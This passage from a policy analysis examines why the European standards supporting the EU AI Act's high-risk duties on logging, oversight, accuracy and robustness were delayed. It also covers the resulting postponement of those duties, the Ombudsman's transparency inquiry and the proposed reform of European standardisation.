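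Both descriptions can be true. The secretariat told the Council that many of the experts were new to standards drafting, and someone who knows how to train a model may never have written a requirement that an auditor can verify. The committee had too few people who could do both and had the time. Earlier in 2025, JTC 21 had issued a paper with tips for experts on coping with stress from their workload. In December, the group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions, and the French standards body was only then preparing training materials for the committee's members, four and a half years after the committee was created.

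The committee's size also added work. The risk management project alone drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration. Having more participants may well have improved the drafts and made them more legitimate, but it also slowed consensus. The October package moved the writing to a smaller group to avoid this delay.

The lack of ready-made international standards also contributed to the delays, though more for some parts than others. Smith points out that the EU wanted standards in areas where there was "no existing state of the art" to write down. The Joint Research Centre had noted in 2024 that the international texts that did exist mostly had a different purpose from the Act's. Hallensleben also mentioned the difficulty of matching the content and timetables of international projects. The order in which the parts advanced fits this explanation. Logging, which can draw on a detailed international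 standard, went to enquiry first, while robustness, for which the existing series covers only neural networks, is among the last. But even logging was over a year late, so missing source material cannot fully explain the delays.

The last possible cause of the delay is the Commission's own checks. In Copenhagen its representatives said they would assess each standard it had ordered both before the enquiry and before citation. This clearly delayed the cybersecurity standard. The Commission found so much to improve in the working draft that the team undertook what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise", and the enquiry opened only in May 2026.

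No public document gives the reason for the delay to prEN 18229, so the evidence is circumstantial. The working group held its last review meeting on logging, transparency and human oversight on 9 January 2026 and then sent the draft to the Commission. The December calendar had scheduled the enquiry for two weeks after that meeting, but the draft came out four and a half months after it and covered only logging. Commission officials may have taken longer than planned or asked for changes, or the committee may have decided by itself to split the text again.

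The Commission defends early checks by saying they catch faults that would otherwise lead to rejection at the end. It told the Ombudsman that such rejections used to be common when outside consultants did the assessment. EN 18286 gives the argument some support. Officials had reviewed a draft in February 2025, and the Commission cited the finished standard about three months after its adoption. Spending a few months on checks before the enquiry is reasonable if it prevents a refusal after publication, when the committee would have to reopen a text that national bodies had already approved.

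## Calls for delay, fallback measures and the postponement of the law

The high-risk duties were still due to begin on 2 August 2026, although the drafts were late. When CEN and CENELEC admitted the delay in April 2025, it became clear that providers would have little or no time to apply the standards before the duties began. The Commission could keep the date, write substitute requirements itself or ask the legislators for a postponement. In July 2025 it ruled out a pause, but in November it proposed one.

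### From "no pause" to a proposed delay

In April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers if the standards were late, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. Regnier added that standards are not mandatory and that companies can develop high-risk systems without them. At that point the Commission was offering help with meeting the deadline and had not suggested moving it.

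In early June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, went further and told national ministers that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards and guidelines were not ready. But on 4 July Regnier told reporters that there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause.

The Commission kept to that answer for four and a half months. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. This reversed its position on high-risk systems. Companies had also wanted a pause for the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but those rules took effect in August 2025 as planned.

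### Who wanted a pause and who opposed it

On 3 July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had called for a pause a week earlier because important parts of the framework were still missing.

In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, criticised the EU for bringing the Act into force without common standards, and Poland and Czechia also signalled support for a delay. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany called for a 12-month postponement of the high-risk rules.

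The best argument for a pause is that a provider has to settle what its software records, and how a person can override it, long before the product goes on sale. If it guesses in 2026 and the standard asks for something else in 2027, it pays for the work twice. Regnier is right that standards are legally voluntary, but that only partly answers this argument, because a provider without one loses the presumption of conformity, which could make a large difference to a small company.

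In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider digital package, which included the AI amendment. They wrote to the Commission that the package would be the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. Social Democrat and Green members of the European Parliament also objected. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned about the effect on fundamental rights and asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

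Their best argument is that people bear the risk in the meantime. The European Commission's own *AI Act* page says that it can be hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone "in a hiring decision", and that existing law gives some protection but not enough. Rejected applicants have only that protection during the delay.

Supporters of a pause can reply that a duty protects few people if nobody knows how to check it, but this is more convincing for robustness than for logging. It is hard to show that a system is "as resilient as possible" without an agreed method, whereas a recruitment company can record the software version, the score and the recruiter's decision without a standard. The legislators could have postponed Article 15, which covers robustness, and kept Article 12, which covers logging, on its original date, roughly as the data protection authorities suggested.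 They postponed all the requirements together, which is simpler for companies but gives up some protection that companies could already have provided.

### What could replace a missing standard

Article 41 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to adopt common specifications as a substitute for a standard. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as with a cited standard. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

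The Commission can use this power only under two conditions. First, CEN and CENELEC must have refused the order, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with it or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable period.

The first condition is met for Articles 12 to 15 because CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. Whether the second is met is debatable. CEN and CENELEC expect to publish the logging part in May 2027, so a reference could follow within months. No publication date has been forecast for accuracy and robustness, so the Commission would have a stronger case that the second condition is met for those requirements.

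In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was "not planning to develop common specifications", though it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. Article 41 also allows common specifications when standards are late, but the Commission does not appear to have proposed any for Articles 12 to 15 since then. The European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the missed deadlines and unfinished standards but mentions no such proposal.

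The Commission's stated reason is that standardisation captures the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. Copyright is a practical obstacle too. The quickest way to write a common specification on logging would be to start from the committee's draft, but CEN and CENELEC rules give those two bodies the right to exploit the experts' contributions. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) calls the copyright question unresolved for common specifications in general. It also warns that extending their use to more EU laws before the planned reform of standard-setting could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. An AI provider might also adapt its product to a common specification and then again to a harmonised standard, because the Commission has to repeal the specification once it cites a standard covering the same requirements.

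Guidelines are easier to issue but weaker. They explain how the Commission reads the law, and an authority will probably take them seriously, but they create no presumption of conformity and do not bind the courts. CADE has reported that the Commission is preparing fallback guidelines because the standards are late. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

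JTC 21 is also writing a technical report, TR 18347, to explain how its standards relate to each other and to the Act. According to the abstract of CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report contains neither guidance nor requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity. A provider could use it to find the right standard once that standard is published.

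| Instrument | Presumption of conformity | Position for Articles 12 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Yes, once cited | Five parts, none published |
| Common specification | Yes | None known to have been proposed |
| Commission guidelines | No | In preparation, according to CADE |
| TR 18347 | No | Listed as a draft |

### The trigger and the fixed dates

In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to its own decision confirming that adequate standards, common specifications or guidelines were available to support compliance. The duties would begin six months after that decision for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and twelve months after it for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. With or without a decision, they would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

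The trigger directly addressed the companies' complaint, since the duties would normally wait for the tools. But companies could not have known their deadline until the Commission announced it, perhaps only six months ahead. The proposal also rewarded slow work, at least up to the latest dates, because some of the experts helping to write the standards had employers who would benefit from a later start. That is an odd incentive for a law to create, although there is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 would have acted on it.

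In March 2026 the Council and the Parliament each adopted a negotiating position that replaced the trigger with fixed dates, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made the Commission's two latest possible dates the starting dates. According to the European Parliament's overview, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The overview gives 29 May 2026 as the date both institutions adopted the regulation, while other accounts put the Parliament's vote in June.

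Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they bring back the original problem, because the accuracy duty will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the accuracy standard is still missing.

### A recruitment tool under each timetable

The hypothetical provider whose software scores CVs first had to comply by 2 August 2026.

| Timetable | Duties begin | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | – |
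| Proposed trigger, decision on 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Proposed trigger, decision on 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Proposed trigger, no decision | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |

The postponement came very late for this provider. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. By then a cautious company would already have paid for most of the work, while one that had gambled on a delay would have saved the money, at least for a while.

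The extra sixteen months may not be enough for the standards either. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging part on 30 May 2027, as forecast, and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with EN 18286, the reference would appear in mid-August. Providers would then have three and a half months to compare their logs with the standard and change them. They would have about six and a half months if the logging part moved as fast as EN 18286 from the enquiry onwards. They cannot yet plan at all for accuracy and robustness.

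On those dates, the trigger would hardly have helped. Even if the Commission had made its decision on the day of a mid-August 2027 citation, the six months' notice would have ended in February 2028, after the latest start date for the duties. The Commission could have started the duties much earlier only by treating guidelines or common specifications as adequate support.

The postponement can also keep some systems outside the high-risk rules after those rules begin to apply. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission's proposal moved this cut-off together with the starting date. Under the proposal, a CV tool launched in March 2027 could stay outside the rules for as long as its design remained much the same. Under the original timetable, it would have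 had to comply from its first sale.

### Relief and the charge of buying time

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI for purposes such as credit scoring, were among those who welcomed the delay. Their relief was partial, because from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a later start leaves those demands in place. She counts seventeen months of delay for Annex III systems, but August 2026 to December 2027 is sixteen. Civil society groups, by contrast, attacked the postponement as a retreat from protections the EU had already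 agreed.

Postponing the law solves nothing if the duties themselves are excessive, as Raposo thinks. But if the main problem was that providers had no agreed way of meeting those duties, the committee needed more time, and the delay will have been useful where the standards arrive before December 2027. That looks realistic for logging and human oversight. For accuracy and robustness, the delay may turn out to have been a mistake.

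### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, received a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory in July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. It also wanted rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

Its concern about membership goes back to a report it published in January 2025. According to Euronews (2025), the group found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of those working on AI in the French standards body, 50% in the British and 58% in the Dutch. In the same report, Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to focus more on a process than on a specific outcome, and that a CE mark would not guarantee an unbiased system. As the Commission points out, industry experts have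 knowledge the committee needs, but it matters who decides which steps are enough when a standard leaves so much to procedure.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which require the Commission to monitor these bodies' work in detail.

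In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and assess the result, but maintained that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. The Commission conceded little on access to documents, arguing that releasing minutes and drafts would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

The Commission had also told the complainants that its digital department does not receive the committee's agendas and minutes "directly". This answer is narrow, because the Commission can apparently read such documents online, even though it does not count them as its own. In a letter of January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had explained that the minutes are uploaded to the committee's online platform after each meeting, and it later told the Ombudsman that five officials in the responsible unit have access to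 the committee's folders there.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to do what it could to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added several non-binding suggestions. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the public has a right to see working documents, as the European Ombudsman had noted in April.

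### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. Several of its measures address problems that caused or worsened the delay to prEN 18229. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it orders and clearer rules for common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure". The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised.

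The most relevant idea here is to allow "interim deliverables" to support conformity while the full standard is still in progress. A provider might then rely on a finished section about storing logs, for example, while the committee was still deciding which events to record. The benefit would depend on the legal weight of the interim text and on how much the final version could still change. If it changed a lot, companies that had followed the interim text might face the double work they feared in 2025.

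The proposal would also introduce transparency and accountability requirements and free public repositories for standards developed under EU law. This partly meets what Corporate Europe Observatory wanted, although free access to a finished standard would not show who argued for which clause.

Writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. She writes that the current system has adapted too little to fast-moving fields, particularly software. SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, was more critical. It warned in a press release, published by EUbusiness as *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce smaller firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, even though they also use standards to compete.

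The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. They took about half a year to agree on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was shorter and had a hard deadline. CEN and CENELEC will therefore probably have to finish at least the logging and human oversight parts of the standard under the existing rules.
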